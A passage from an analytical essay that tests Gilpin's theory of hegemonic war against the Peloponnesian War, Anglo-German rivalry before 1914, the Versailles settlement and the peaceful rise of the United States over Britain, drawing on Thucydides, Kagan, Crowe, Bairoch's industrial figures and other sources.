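The Corcyraeans argued that war with Sparta was coming anyway, and that Corinth would take over their fleet if it beat them. The combined fleet would have had 270 ships on paper, close to the 300 that Athens had fit for sea. This would have been the largest sudden shift of power in the whole episode. The Corinthians replied that war was avoidable, but that an Athenian alliance with Corcyra would make it inevitable.

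The Athenians argued until dark, met again the next day and compromised by agreeing to defend Corcyra against attack but not to join it in attacking Corinth. They sent ten ships, with orders to fight only if the Corinthians were about to land. Kagan thinks Pericles meant this small force as a signal that would deter Corinth without alarming Sparta. The Corinthians attacked anyway and were winning when twenty more Athenian ships appeared. They then withdrew, perhaps afraid that a much larger fleet was following.

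Two more quarrels followed that winter. Potidaea, in northern Greece, paid tribute to Athens but was a colony of Corinth, which still sent it magistrates each year. The Athenians suspected a revolt and ordered a fleet to pull down its sea walls. By the time the fleet arrived, Potidaea had rebelled, encouraged by a secret promise that Sparta would invade Attica. About 2,000 Corinthian "volunteers" went to help the town, and Athens besieged it. Athens also passed the Megarian decree, which shut Megara out of the Athenian market and every harbour in the empire. Megara had returned to Sparta's side in 446 and had helped Corinth at sea. In Kagan's view, the decree was meant to punish Megara and warn others without attacking a Spartan ally.

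In the summer of 432 Corinth took its complaints to the Spartan assembly. In the speech Thucydides gives them, the Corinthians said that Sparta alone waited until an enemy had nearly doubled in size instead of crushing it early. They asked the Spartans not to let the Peloponnese lose the prestige it had held under Sparta's ancestors, and hinted that Corinth would otherwise look for another alliance. Gilpin expected a dominant power's allies to behave this way once it started to look weak.

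The Spartan king Archidamus argued for delay. He said that Sparta had too few ships and too little money, and that burning Attica's fields would not win the war, which the Spartans' children might inherit. In two or three years, he argued, Sparta would be much stronger, with new allies and more money, and could attack if it still wanted to. The usual argument for preventive war is that waiting will weaken one's own side, but Archidamus expected it to strengthen Sparta. An official named Sthenelaidas answered that Athens was wronging Sparta's allies and that Sparta should go to war for the sake of its honour. A large majority voted that Athens had broken the treaty.

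Embassies went back and forth over the following months. The Spartans told Athens to lift the siege of Potidaea and to respect the independence of the island of Aegina. Above all, they said Athens could avoid war by revoking the Megarian decree. Athens refused. The last Spartan embassy dropped the old complaints and demanded that Athens leave the Greeks independent, which would have ended its empire.

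Pericles urged the Athenians to hold firm even on the decree. "This trifle", he said, "contains the whole seal and trial of your resolution". If they gave way, Sparta would conclude that they were frightened and demand something bigger, whereas a refusal would teach the Spartans to treat them "more as equals". He argued that the size of the demand didn't matter, because an order from an equal, issued before any attempt at a legal settlement, was a claim to superiority, and obeying it would mean accepting that claim.

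This is almost exactly Hawtrey's account of prestige, some 2,300 years earlier, and it has the same weakness, since a city that reasons this way can never make even a small concession. Sparta had a similar problem, because abandoning Megara and Potidaea would have shown its allies that it could not protect them. Pericles' suspicion was reasonable, since Sparta had no way to promise that it would stop at Megara. Sparta's last demand seems to confirm his suspicion, but it came only after Athens had refused the smaller ones, so nobody can tell what a concession would have led to.

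Arbitration was a way around this, because a city that accepts a judge's ruling has not given in to its rival. Athens offered it, but according to Thucydides, Pericles complained that Sparta would neither ask for arbitration nor accept it. In another lecture, *The Peloponnesian War, Part I* (2008), Kagan calls the arbitration clause the key provision that could have prevented the war. It is less clear who could have judged the dispute. Most of the important cities belonged to one side or the other. The oracle at Delphi had settled a dispute over a colony only a year or two earlier, but it leaned towards Sparta and reportedly promised the Spartans victory when they consulted it about this war.

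### Was Athens still growing?

Thucydides thought these quarrels hid the real reason for the war. In Charles Foster Smith's 1919 translation, he calls "the growth of the Athenians to greatness" the truest explanation, because it frightened the Spartans and forced them to war. He repeats the point after the vote at Sparta, writing that fear of Athenian power moved the Spartans more than their allies' speeches did, since they saw most of Greece already subject to Athens.

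In a book that The Strategy Bridge quotes, Kagan objects that Athenian power "did not grow between 445 and 435", and that any later increase came from the alliance with Corcyra, when the crisis had already begun. Athens had lost Megara and its northern allies in 446 and had not tried to recover them. It had tightened its grip on its existing empire, which some scholars count as growth. Kagan calls this consolidation, and notes that nobody seems to have complained about it during the final crisis. He thinks Thucydides' explanation works very well for the earlier war, which followed a real jump in Athenian power, but not for the war of 431.

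The events of 440 support him. The island of Samos, one of the strongest members of the empire, rebelled with help from a Persian governor, and Byzantium rebelled too. Sparta called its allies together to discuss attacking Athens. Sparta could hardly have hoped for a better moment for a preventive war, but the alliance decided against one. The Corinthians later said they had argued for peace. Kagan infers that Athens had reassured them by showing no ambitions in the west, where Corinth had its colonies and much of its trade, though he concedes that no ancient writer says so directly.

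Gilpin granted that Athenian power might already have peaked before the war, but wrote that "the reality of the situation is not particularly relevant", because the Spartans believed Athens was getting stronger. They had come to think time was against them, so they only had to decide when to fight.

This reply is plausible about Sparta but weakens the theory. In Gilpin's explanation, real changes in farming, trade and fleets are supposed to create the pressure for war. If a mistaken belief has the same effect, those changes are no longer necessary, and the theory is about governments that fear decline, whether or not they are declining. It also becomes very hard to refute, because a historian can cite fear whenever the evidence shows that a rival wasn't growing. Gilpin admits that the theory handles perceptions badly, which is a problem if its founding case depends on them.

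The reply also needs evidence of what the Spartans believed, and that evidence comes mostly from Thucydides, whose judgement is in dispute. Other evidence is mixed. The Strategy Bridge cites the classicist A. W. Gomme, who thought Sparta considered Athens fairly quiet and not too strong on land, and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who thinks the Spartans expected to win in a single battle. Such confidence is compatible with a preventive motive, since a state that expects to win now but fears its position will worsen has good reason to fight soon. But Sparta also sent at least four embassies to Athens to try to prevent the war, and let most of a year pass between the vote and the invasion.

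Gilpin could have defended himself better by looking at a longer period. Athens' power may not have grown in the fifteen years before the war, but it had grown enormously over the previous fifty. But Thucydides writes that the Spartans were fully aware of this growth and did little about it for most of the period, partly because wars at home kept them busy. They acted when Athens began to encroach on their own alliance. The long rise of Athens therefore helps explain why a quarrel over Epidamnus could pull in nearly all of Greece, as Gilpin's theory predicts. It doesn't explain why the Spartans voted for war in 432 rather than 440. The complaints of Corinth and Megara explain that timing much better.

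In an essay for The Strategy Bridge, Ali Wyne argues that Sparta worried less about Athenian power itself than about Athens spreading democracy, which might set off another helot revolt. Gilpin comes close to this view when he writes that the Megarian decree alarmed Sparta because Athens might regain Megara, reach into the Peloponnese and help the helots to rebel. A state with that fear is worried about its survival at home, and would be even if its rank among the Greeks were secure.

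### What Thucydides did not claim

Modern readers often treat the "truest cause" as a law of politics. The best-known English wording, Richard Crawley's, encourages this reading because it says that Athenian growth and Spartan alarm made war "inevitable". In Smith's version, they "forced" the Spartans to war. This leaves more room for choice, because people say that circumstances forced them to do something when they had other options but disliked them all. Kagan, who rejects inevitability himself, still thinks Thucydides believed the war became inevitable at some point.

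The political scientist Graham Allison began popularising the phrase "Thucydides Trap" in 2012, and American and Chinese commentators now use it about each other's countries. Greer, in *Thucydides Roundtable, Books I & II*, doubts that Thucydides meant the sentence behind the phrase as a general theory of why great powers fight. Thucydides hoped his book would help people interpret a future that would resemble the past, but that is a weaker claim than a law, and his own narrative includes decades in which Athens grew and Sparta mostly stayed at home.

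Gilpin's reading of Thucydides is fairly free too. He has Thucydides reasoning through thesis (Sparta), antithesis (Athens) and synthesis, a scheme more familiar from nineteenth-century German philosophy. He also writes that a rising commercial class in Athens overthrew a hereditary monarchy. In Thucydides, hereditary monarchy is the old form of government in Greece generally, tyrannies replaced it, and Sparta put down the tyrants of Athens. Gilpin's account of a trading elite taking power and building an empire depends partly on this supposed revolution.

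Historians also disagree about what kind of explanation Thucydides was giving. Gilpin found in him a theory of how the structure of a system produces war, whereas Kagan admires him for explaining war by what people feel, including fear and wounded honour. In *The Peloponnesian War, Part II* (2008), Kagan calls him a revisionist who wanted to correct his contemporaries, who blamed the war on quarrels such as the one over Megara. Lendon sides with the contemporaries. Frechette (2012) reports in *H-Net Review of Lendon, Song of Wrath* that Lendon sets aside Thucydides' "truest cause" and returns to the open charges and disputes that Thucydides had pushed into the background.

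### Who began it, and who won

Gilpin wrote that most historians treat the Megarian decree as the act that set off the war, but one can as easily call it a move in a war that Sparta's side had already begun. Thucydides records that the fighting started in the spring of 431, when a little over 300 men from Thebes, an ally of Sparta, entered the town of Plataea at night. The Spartans then invaded Attica. Years later, according to Thucydides, they came to feel that the fault had been more their own, because the Thebans had attacked during a truce and Sparta had refused Athens's offer of arbitration.

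On that evidence Sparta, the dominant power, moved first, which fits the preventive-war explanation. But its allies pushed it hard, and Corinth had been seeking conflict since the dispute over Epidamnus. A theory about two rival powers has no obvious place for a third city that draws one of them into war.

Sparta won in 404, after nearly three decades of war. Kagan attributes the defeat of Athens to rebellions in its empire and Persian help for the rebels, combined with Sparta's war on land. Sparta then led Greece for 33 years, until Thebes broke its power at the battle of Leuctra in 371. In the longer run Macedon, a kingdom to the north, benefited most, because it came to dominate cities that had weakened one another by fighting.

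The war did not close the gap between power and prestige. Gilpin's cycle should end with a ranking that reflects the new distribution of power, and by his own account the new sources of power were ships, trade and money. But the war gave first place to Sparta, the city that had adapted to them least, and Sparta could not hold it for long. Gilpin did allow that an outsider might gain first place, and wrote that the theory does not predict a war's consequences. But Macedon became supreme two generations later, through its own growth, so its supremacy can hardly count as settling a contest between Athens and Sparta.

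## Britain and Germany to 1914, and the settlement of 1919

Thucydides is almost the only source for what the Spartans feared, but historians of the First World War have production statistics, shipbuilding lists and the files of several foreign ministries. They can measure how far power had shifted before 1914, and then examine how governments interpreted the shift.

### Factories, steel and battleships

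The best-known estimates of industrial strength come from the economic historian Paul Bairoch. The historian Paul Kennedy used them in a 1987 book, and the blogger kwharbaugh (2005), in *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, copied out his tables:

| | Britain | Germany | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing, 1880 | 22.9% | 8.5% | 7.6% | 14.7% |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1900 | 18.5% | 13.2% | 8.8% | 23.6% |
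| Share of world manufacturing, 1913 | 13.6% | 14.8% | 8.2% | 32.0% |
| Industrial potential, 1880 (Britain in 1900 = 100) | 73 | 27 | 25 | 47 |
| Industrial potential, 1913 | 127 | 138 | 77 | 298 |

Industrial potential is an index of a country's total manufacturing output. Britain's grew by almost three-quarters over these years, while Germany's grew fivefold and America's more than sixfold, so Britain declined only relative to others. Germany overtook Britain in total output only because it had more people. Bairoch's figures per head for 1913, in a table published by Macmillan, are 115 for Britain, 85 for Germany and 20 for Russia.

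Other estimates give Germany a clearer lead over Britain. Tables published by Fordham University put Germany's share of world industrial production in 1913 at 17.7 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for Britain and 5.5 per cent for Russia. Steel was used for guns, rails and warships, and Germany made about 17 million tons of it in 1913, more than twice Britain's output. The United States made nearly twice as much as Germany, and Russia made less than 5 million tons.

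Germany never overtook Britain at sea. By 1914 the standard measure of a fleet was its number of dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships and battle cruisers that Britain had introduced in 1906. The historian Dirk Bönker counts 45 British dreadnoughts in service or under construction when the war began, and 26 German ones (*Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, 1914-1918-online, 2015). The United States had about ten in service, and Russia had not yet finished its first.

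### Great powers and world powers

The ranking of states in place when Germany unified dated from the Congress of Vienna in 1815. On the Continent, the great powers settled disputes through the Concert of Europe, a practice of holding conferences that all of them attended. Germany had no cause to complain about its standing on the Continent. After it beat France in 1871, it was the strongest land power in Europe, and it hosted the conferences where the powers redrew Balkan borders in 1878 and set rules for colonising Africa in 1884–85.

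Britain was the leading power outside Europe. It ruled nearly a quarter of the world's land, and since 1889 its declared policy had been to keep a navy equal to the next two largest combined. Eyre Crowe's *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907) is the fullest contemporary account of how this looked from Berlin, though it is hostile to Germany. Crowe, a senior clerk at the British Foreign Office, wrote that German merchants had gone out into a world where Britain, France and even the Netherlands gave the orders and Germany was at best an honoured guest. In his account, there seemed to the Germans to be a class of "World Powers" above the great powers, and they concluded that their country must join it.

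Germany came late to colonial expansion. From 1884 it took South-West Africa, Cameroon, Togo, East Africa and part of New Guinea, and later Samoa, some other Pacific islands and the Chinese port of Kiaochow. Other states hurried to claim what was left. Crowe thought Germany's gains meagre and of doubtful value. He reported that many Germans agreed and wanted real colonies, where emigrants could settle without ceasing to be German, but by then other states had claimed such land. Gilpin's first condition for a hegemonic war, a shortage of room to expand, fits this period well.

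The rules of the sea also favoured Britain. During the South African War of 1899–1902, British warships exercised an old right to stop neutral merchant ships and search them for contraband. Germany threatened serious trouble, and Britain in practice gave up the right. The German emperor, Wilhelm II, then told his people that only the lack of a stronger fleet had prevented him from doing more. Crowe argued that other countries put up with British naval supremacy because Britain traded freely with everyone, so a country that could not rule the sea itself would rather Britain did so than anybody else. This is close to Gilpin's notion of a legitimate order, though Crowe's argument is less persuasive to a country that thinks it might rule the sea itself.

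By the industrial figures, Germany had overtaken Britain, but its empire was a small fraction of the size of Britain's. Nobody underrated German strength, so Hawtrey's account of reputation lagging behind real power hardly applies. Instead, Germany's share of territory and influence lagged behind its power. Crowe rejected even that claim. In his view, Germany wanted a larger part in the world than it had "under the present distribution of material power", which makes it overambitious rather than undervalued. The German case is stronger if power is measured by steel mills than if it is measured by battleships, which support Crowe's view.

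### A fleet built for equality

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz designed the German fleet set out in the navy laws of 1898 and 1900. It was to have two-thirds as many capital ships as Britain's, enough for a real chance in a defensive battle in the North Sea. According to Bönker, Tirpitz expected that the fleet would force Britain to accept Germany as its equal among global empires, and he did not build it to attack Britain.

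Germany's naval build-up was an attempt to gain rank through visible strength. The navy law of 1906 adopted the new dreadnought type and provided for three large ships a year, and the law of 1908 raised that to four. In 1909 the British public panicked over rumours that Germany was secretly building faster still. The Liberal government ordered many ships and raised taxes to pay for them, which led to a constitutional crisis. Germany could not keep up, because its political system made new taxes much harder to pass. Its 26 ships in 1914 fell short even of the 30 that Tirpitz's ratio required. Bönker thinks Britain had won the race almost as soon as it started, though German naval leaders struggled to admit this until the war.

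Hawtrey supposed that governments able to measure strength exactly would settle contests of prestige without fighting. A dreadnought race comes as close to exact measurement as real life is likely to allow. Britain and Germany could count each other's hulls, and Britain was clearly ahead, but Germany still did not accept second place.

Negotiations also failed. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, went to Berlin to seek a deal. Britain wanted to keep its naval lead at a lower cost, and Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in return for building fewer ships. Tirpitz could block any agreement he disliked, and Britain would not sign one that left it worse off.

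Britain had meanwhile been settling its other quarrels. It made an alliance with Japan in 1902 and colonial agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, and it gave way to the United States in the Caribbean. Gilpin regards this as a model of successful retrenchment, in which a declining power gave up distant commitments to concentrate on the one dangerous challenger. But Bönker finds that until well after 1906 British naval planners worried mainly about France and Russia, which suggests that the first agreements served to reduce those dangers and only later proved useful against Germany. Gilpin partly concedes this in a footnote, where he writes that Britain was responding to disequilibrium, "conscious or not".

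### Morocco

The agreement of 1904 promised France British diplomatic support in Morocco. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told his parliament he had no objection. A year later Russia, France's only ally, was losing a war to Japan, and Germany threatened France with war unless it submitted the Moroccan question to a European conference. The French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, fell from office. Crowe thought Germany could have succeeded completely at this point by offering France friendly terms instead of continuing to threaten it, since the French were starting to think that Britain's friendship brought them only danger.

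France then asked Britain for a military alliance. Britain declined, but warned Germany that the British public would probably insist on helping France if war broke out. At the Algeciras conference in 1906, Germany made the concessions it had hoped to avoid. Bülow dismissed Friedrich von Holstein, the official behind the policy. Crowe noted that both sides had been bluffing. Delcassé had taken no military precautions, and the Germans had counted on French fear and British timidity. He also saw that Germany had turned the Anglo-French settlement of colonial disputes into a habit of joint resistance, the outcome it had meant to prevent.

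In 1911 French troops marched to Fez, and Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir to demand compensation. David Lloyd George, a British minister previously known for favoring peace, said publicly that Britain would not let others treat it as if it did not count. Germany accepted a piece of the French Congo and left Morocco to France.

Gilpin's theory explains Germany's behavior in these crises fairly well, because it predicts that a state that thinks its rank is too low will use threats to raise it. The theory is less helpful in explaining why the threats kept failing. Germany was a formidable opponent for France or Britain alone, but each time it pressed one of them, it drew in the other. A rising state's rank depends on how many others will line up against it, which its steel output does not determine.

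### What Crowe made of it

Crowe wrote his memorandum between the two Moroccan crises to work out what Germany wanted. He could find no substantive quarrel between the two countries. Since 1884 Britain had met practically every known German demand, usually after bluster and sharp practice in Berlin. He compared the German government to a blackmailer because each settlement had led to a new demand.

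Crowe offered two explanations. Germany might be deliberately seeking supremacy in Europe and at sea, which would end in the destruction of the British Empire. Or it might have no clear plan, and be promoting its trade and culture wherever it could while leaving the future to chance. Crowe saw a flaw in the first explanation, since a government with such a plan would have stayed on good terms with Britain until it was ready to strike, and Germany had instead antagonized Britain. The second implied that the people making German policy were muddled.

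Crowe then argued that Britain didn't need to decide whether German policy was drift or design. Drift could turn into design at any stage, and a Germany that became dominant without planning to would be just as dangerous as one that had planned it. German assurances might be sincere and still impossible to keep. This is the commitment problem, which Fearon formalized about ninety years later.

Crowe's recommendations were milder than his reputation suggests. He thought Britain should not oppose German trade, coaling stations or even the German fleet, since trying to dictate the fleet's size would only encourage the Germans to build more. He wanted Britain to build two ships for every German one instead. He also did not want a weak Germany, because that would leave France and Russia too strong. But he wanted Britain to stop making concessions for the sake of goodwill. Classics of Strategy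 quotes his closing call for "unbending determination" in upholding British rights everywhere.

Crowe's history of the relationship blamed the friction entirely on Germany, though he admitted in a footnote that the Foreign Office's own records for much of the period were "sadly incomplete". Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the department's senior official, wrote a rebuttal. He thought that to foreigners the British Empire must look like a giant sprawled across the globe, with gouty fingers and toes, who screamed whenever anyone came near. On this view, the rules Crowe defended were Britain's own, and a new power could hardly act without coming up against them.

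### A war that began in the Balkans

The war started over a different dispute. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Germany promised Austria support whatever followed, and Austria attacked Serbia a month after the shooting. Russia mobilised on Serbia's behalf. Germany then declared war on Russia and France and invaded Belgium, which brought Britain into the war. Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, recalls that the Harvard historian Albert Bushnell Hart told New York Times readers on 2 August that Austrian fear of a Serb empire was the real cause. Within weeks people in the Allied countries were blaming Germany for everything, a view that Williamson thinks is only now fading.

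Gilpin's theory allows for this, since any quarrel can start a hegemonic war if the structure around it is unstable. He also follows Hawtrey in tracing the conflict to the retreat of the Ottoman Empire. The Ottomans had lost nearly all their European territory by 1913, Austria and Russia both cared about what replaced them, and Serbia had almost doubled in size. The Balkans therefore had a gap between power and order that was separate from the one between Britain and Germany.

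A similar crisis over Serbia had failed to start a general war in 1912, which suggests that more than a trigger was missing and makes the case fit the theory less well. The historian John Röhl, interviewed in Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014), says that Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, warned the German ambassador on 4 December 1912 that Russia would fight if Austria attacked Serbia. Russia had backed down in 1909, after Austria annexed Bosnia, and could not accept a second humiliation. Grey had also made Britain's position clear. Wilhelm II called in his generals and admirals. By Röhl's account, they decided to withdraw the support already promised to Austria and to postpone a general war until a large army bill had taken effect and the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea was wide enough for dreadnoughts, in the summer of 1914.

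Historians disagree about how much that meeting settled. One of the admirals present wrote in his diary that the result amounted to almost nothing. But Röhl makes a wider point in another interview for Cambridge University Press that does not depend on how much the meeting settled. He thinks historians have underestimated how close Europe came to war that winter, when the threat of British intervention restrained Germany and the loss of German support restrained Austria. For him the great mystery is why the same men in Berlin acted differently a year and a half later.

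The distribution of industrial power barely changed in those eighteen months, so it cannot be the answer. In July 1914 Grey proposed a conference of the less involved powers, the Concert's usual remedy, and Germany rejected it. Bönker judges that the naval race did not cause the decision for war, though it worsened relations and influenced Britain's choice to join in. Losing the race also added to German leaders' panic that their country would soon no longer be a first-rank power. Gilpin gives the race a larger role, calling the distrust it created a major factor in turning a minor Balkan dispute into a struggle among all the powers.

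### Germany looks east

In 1914 Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by roughly 40 per cent by 1917, and it was using French loans to build railways that would carry troops to the German border faster. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, thought that Germany should fight before this work was complete, according to a later note by the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor in 1914, eventually said much the same. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, quotes his admission that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". His reasons were the constant threat of attack and the growing likelihood that it would become inevitable.

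He was speaking after the event and had every reason to present the war as self-defence. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had wanted war to make their country a world power, as a rising challenger would. Still, many historians now accept fear of Russia as a main motive. The political scientist Marc Trachtenberg, as summarised by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians of diplomacy, argues that the war was preventive on Germany's part, but that this does not make Germany chiefly responsible, because Russian and French leaders were thinking along similar lines. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* likewise finds that every great-power government feared that a major war was bound to come soon.

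On Bairoch's figures, Russia was not gaining on Germany industrially. Germany had about one and a half times Russia's industrial potential in 1900 and 1.8 times in 1913, and Russia's share of world manufacturing had slipped a little. Fordham University's index of industrial production suggests the opposite, with Russian output growing about 160 per cent between 1885–94 and 1905–13 and German output about 120 per cent. Russia also had more than twice as many people. German planners, though, were counting divisions and the days trains would take to deliver them, rather than comparing factories. On that measure, Russia's plans were alarming and had a set date.

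Fearon's model predicts a preventive attack when a large, fast shift of military power is foreseeable. Nothing Russia could have promised in 1914 would have bound it in 1917. This explains Berlin's hurry better than Germany's place in the ranking does. It also explains why 1914 looked like a better year for war than 1912 or 1917, because the German army bill would have taken effect before the Russian programme did.

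Germany was a rising power in London's eyes and a declining one in its own, which is awkward for Gilpin's theory. One can save the theory by separating two hierarchies. On the Continent, Germany was the dominant power and struck at a rising Russia, while in the wider world Germany was the rising power and Britain the defender. On this reading, a preventive war on the Continent became a war for world leadership when Britain entered it. This describes the events sensibly, but it does not follow from the theory. Most great powers are rising relative to one neighbour and declining relative to another, so an analyst who chooses the pair afterwards can usually find one that fits.

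The United States is harder for the theory to explain. Its share of world manufacturing rose by 17 percentage points between 1880 and 1913, while Germany's rose by 6, and by 1913 the United States had more industrial potential than Britain and Germany combined. If the size of the mismatch decided who fought, Britain's great war should have been with the United States, which instead joined the war on Britain's side in 1917.

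### The peace of 1919

According to hegemonic war theory, such a war should end with a ranking of states that fits the new distribution of power. The Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, took from Germany about an eighth of its European territory, a tenth of its population and all its colonies. It limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and kept German troops out of the Rhineland. The victors also required reparations and at first kept Germany out of the new League of Nations.

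Gilpin wrote that this settlement, unlike other great peace treaties in Europe, "failed to reflect the new realities of the balance of power". Bairoch's estimates for 1928 and 1938, which kwharbaugh also copied from Kennedy, show how badly:

| Industrial potential (Britain in 1900 = 100) | 1913 | 1928 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 298 | 533 | 528 |
| Germany | 138 | 158 | 214 |
| Britain | 127 | 135 | 181 |
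| France | 57 | 82 | 74 |
| Russia (later the Soviet Union) | 77 | 72 | 152 |
| Japan | 25 | 45 | 88 |

Crowe had warned in 1907 against reducing Germany to a weak power. The treaty restricted Germany as if it were weak but left it the means to be strong. Ten years after its defeat, Germany had more industry than Britain and nearly twice as much as France, the country most anxious to contain it. Its position had also improved because small or new states that could not resist it alone had replaced the Austro-Hungarian and Russian empires along most of its eastern and southern borders.

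Russia had no part in the settlement. The victors did not invite the Bolsheviks, who had seized power in 1917, made a separate peace with Germany, and were fighting a civil war while the conference met. The new borders in eastern Europe left Finland, the Baltic states and much of Poland, all former Russian territory, outside Russian control, and they lasted only as long as Russia was too weak to object. But Soviet industrial potential doubled between 1928 and 1938.

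The United States could have held the arrangement together. President Woodrow Wilson had done the most to design the League, but the Senate rejected the treaty in November 1919 and again in March 1920. By 1928 the country had slightly more industrial potential than the other six powers in Bairoch's list combined. American bankers lent Germany money and American diplomats negotiated over navies, but the government would not guarantee any border in Europe. Gilpin's definition of prestige includes willingness to use power, and in that respect American prestige was low by choice. The theory has no term for a state that, like the United States, becomes the strongest power but declines to lead.

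The League's members promised to submit disputes to arbitration or inquiry and to wait three months after the result before fighting. Gilpin also overstated this commitment when he wrote that the treaty outlawed war except in self-defence. Enforcement fell to Britain and France, which together had less than half as much industry as the United States.

Japan had fought on the winning side and gained Germany's islands in the northern Pacific and its rights in the Chinese province of Shandong. It also received a permanent seat on the League's council. But it wanted the League's founding document to endorse the equality of nations and their citizens regardless of race. Eleven of the seventeen members of the drafting commission voted for a Japanese amendment to do this, but Wilson, in the chair, rejected it because the vote was not unanimous. The Australian prime minister, Billy Hughes, had fought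 hard against the proposal because he thought it threatened his country's ban on Asian immigration. In 1922 a naval treaty limited Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio for years, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

Japan's grievances here were about honour, the older sense of prestige that Gilpin set aside, rather than about being ranked below its strength. In 1928 Japan had a third of Britain's industrial potential and a twelfth of America's, so three-fifths of their battleships was a generous allowance. Japan could reply that only strength in the western Pacific mattered, since its rivals had several oceans to guard and it had one, but the treaty left it supreme there. By either measure, the ratio did not undervalue Japanese power. Japan was insulted by having a fixed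 lower number written into a treaty and, in 1919, by the refusal of a principle that would have taken no ships or territory from the other powers.

### One war or two?

Gilpin concluded that the failure of the 1919 settlement laid the foundation for the Second World War, which he saw as a continuation of the same struggle. In his 1981 book, he followed Carr in describing the interwar years as a twenty-year interregnum, when the old leader could no longer govern the system and the next had not yet taken over.

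When Germany attacked Poland in 1939, it still had the industrial base that had frightened Britain before 1914, but the coalition that had beaten it had broken up. In 1918 that coalition consisted of Britain, France, Italy and a fresh American army, and it had benefited from Russia's earlier losses. None of its European members could match Germany alone. The ranking of states set at Versailles reflected the coalition's combined strength, and after the Americans went home and the Russians stayed outside, no comparable force upheld it. A war may show which alliance is stronger, but alliances change more easily than their members' industrial resources.

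The gap between power and prestige is a less certain cause of the Second World War. Governments began narrowing it by agreement in the 1920s. Germany accepted its western borders at Locarno in 1925 and joined the League the next year. By the end of 1932 the creditors had given up on reparations, and the main powers had conceded Germany equality in armaments in principle. All this happened before Hitler took office. He then rearmed Germany, occupied the Rhineland, and took Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia without a war. By 1939 hardly anything remained of the restrictions of 1919. If the mismatch was the cause, the danger should have fallen as Germany recovered its rank, but it grew. Carr's explanation was that the concessions came too late to satisfy anyone. A simpler explanation is that Hitler, whom the Depression had helped bring to power, wanted a racial empire in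 the east that went far beyond any rank German power could plausibly justify.

The alliances had also changed. Japan and Italy were on the winning side in 1918 but fought on the losing side in the Second World War, and Japan's war began in China, over issues that had little to do with the German border. Anyone who treats the second war as a continuation of the first has to explain why two of the victors became challengers.

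The claim also makes the theory hard to disprove. When a great war produces a stable order, as in 1815, that counts as a success. If no stable order follows, theorists can treat the next war as part of the same conflict and postpone judgment until it ends, so given enough time, any war can be placed in a series that ends in equilibrium.

Gilpin's argument is stronger for the United States than for Germany. American strength had outgrown American rank by 1913, and the gap was enormous after 1919. According to an estimate that Kennedy quotes, the United States had more than half of the world's manufacturing at the end of the Second World War, and this time its government accepted the leadership that the Senate had refused. The second war closed the gap between strength and rank, but no one had gone to war over that gap in 1914 or 1939, and no one had been trying to keep the Americans out of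 first place.

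## Britain and the United States, 1895–1922: a change of rank without war

By 1900 American factories were producing more than Britain's, but the rules in the western hemisphere still dated from a time when the United States was weak. A treaty of 1850 barred either country from taking exclusive control of a canal across Central America. British warships operated from Halifax, Bermuda and Jamaica in the Atlantic and from Esquimalt on Canada's Pacific coast. President James Monroe had declared the Americas closed to new European colonies in 1823, but this Monroe Doctrine had no standing in law. For most of the nineteenth century, the British navy did more than the American navy to keep other Europeans out.

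The American scholar Kori Schake told Stanford News (2017) that the shift from British to American leadership is the only peaceful hegemonic transition in history. Her book *Safe Passage* (2017) traces the shift through nine moments of tension between 1823 and the Second World War. Over that period, according to a Hoover Institution summary (2017), the United States gradually changed the rules Britain had made at its imperial height. Purdue (2018), reviewing the book, quotes Schake's definition of a hegemon as a state that can set the rules among states and enforce them. By that definition, small disputes over who may decide a border or fortify a canal matter a good deal.

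### Venezuela

Venezuela claimed well over half of neighboring British Guiana and for years had asked Britain to submit the border to arbitration. In July 1895 the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, took up Venezuela's case. He told Britain that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent" and that "its fiat is law" in the matters where it chose to intervene.

Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, did not reply until late November, when he wrote that the Monroe Doctrine was not part of international law and that the border did not concern the United States. On 17 December President Grover Cleveland asked Congress to pay for a commission to determine the border, and said the United States should resist any British attempt to take land beyond it. Congress voted $100,000 the next day.

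This resembles Hawtrey's case of a country whose standing falls short of its strength. Salisbury had treated the American demand as bluster. Cleveland's message persuaded British ministers that an American government might fight over a stretch of jungle, although it revealed no new ships or factories (the United States had commissioned its first modern battleships only that year). Salisbury was inclined to let the excitement pass, but most of his cabinet wanted a settlement. In the first days of 1896, Wilhelm II congratulated the president of the Transvaal on defeating a raid from British territory, and the British public became much angrier with Germany than with the Americans.

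Britain agreed to arbitrate in 1897, thereby accepting that Washington could demand this on behalf of a Latin American republic. In return, it obtained a rule that fifty years' possession would give good title to land. The tribunal met in Paris with no Venezuelan members, and in 1899 it awarded Britain about nine-tenths of the disputed territory. Gilpin describes the settlement as "in accordance with American desires" and says that through it Britain in effect acquiesced in American primacy in the Caribbean. He is right about the principle, though Britain kept most of the land. Venezuela still disputes the award.

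Britain also sought a more general promise. In January 1897 Olney and the British ambassador, Julian Pauncefote, signed a treaty that would have sent all major disputes between the two countries to arbitration. The Senate added exemptions until the treaty covered almost nothing, and then rejected it. The vote was 43 in favour and 26 against, three short of the two-thirds majority needed. On Fearon's account of commitment problems, the rising power's refusal to bind itself should have worried Britain, but Britain kept making concessions.

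### A canal and a coastline

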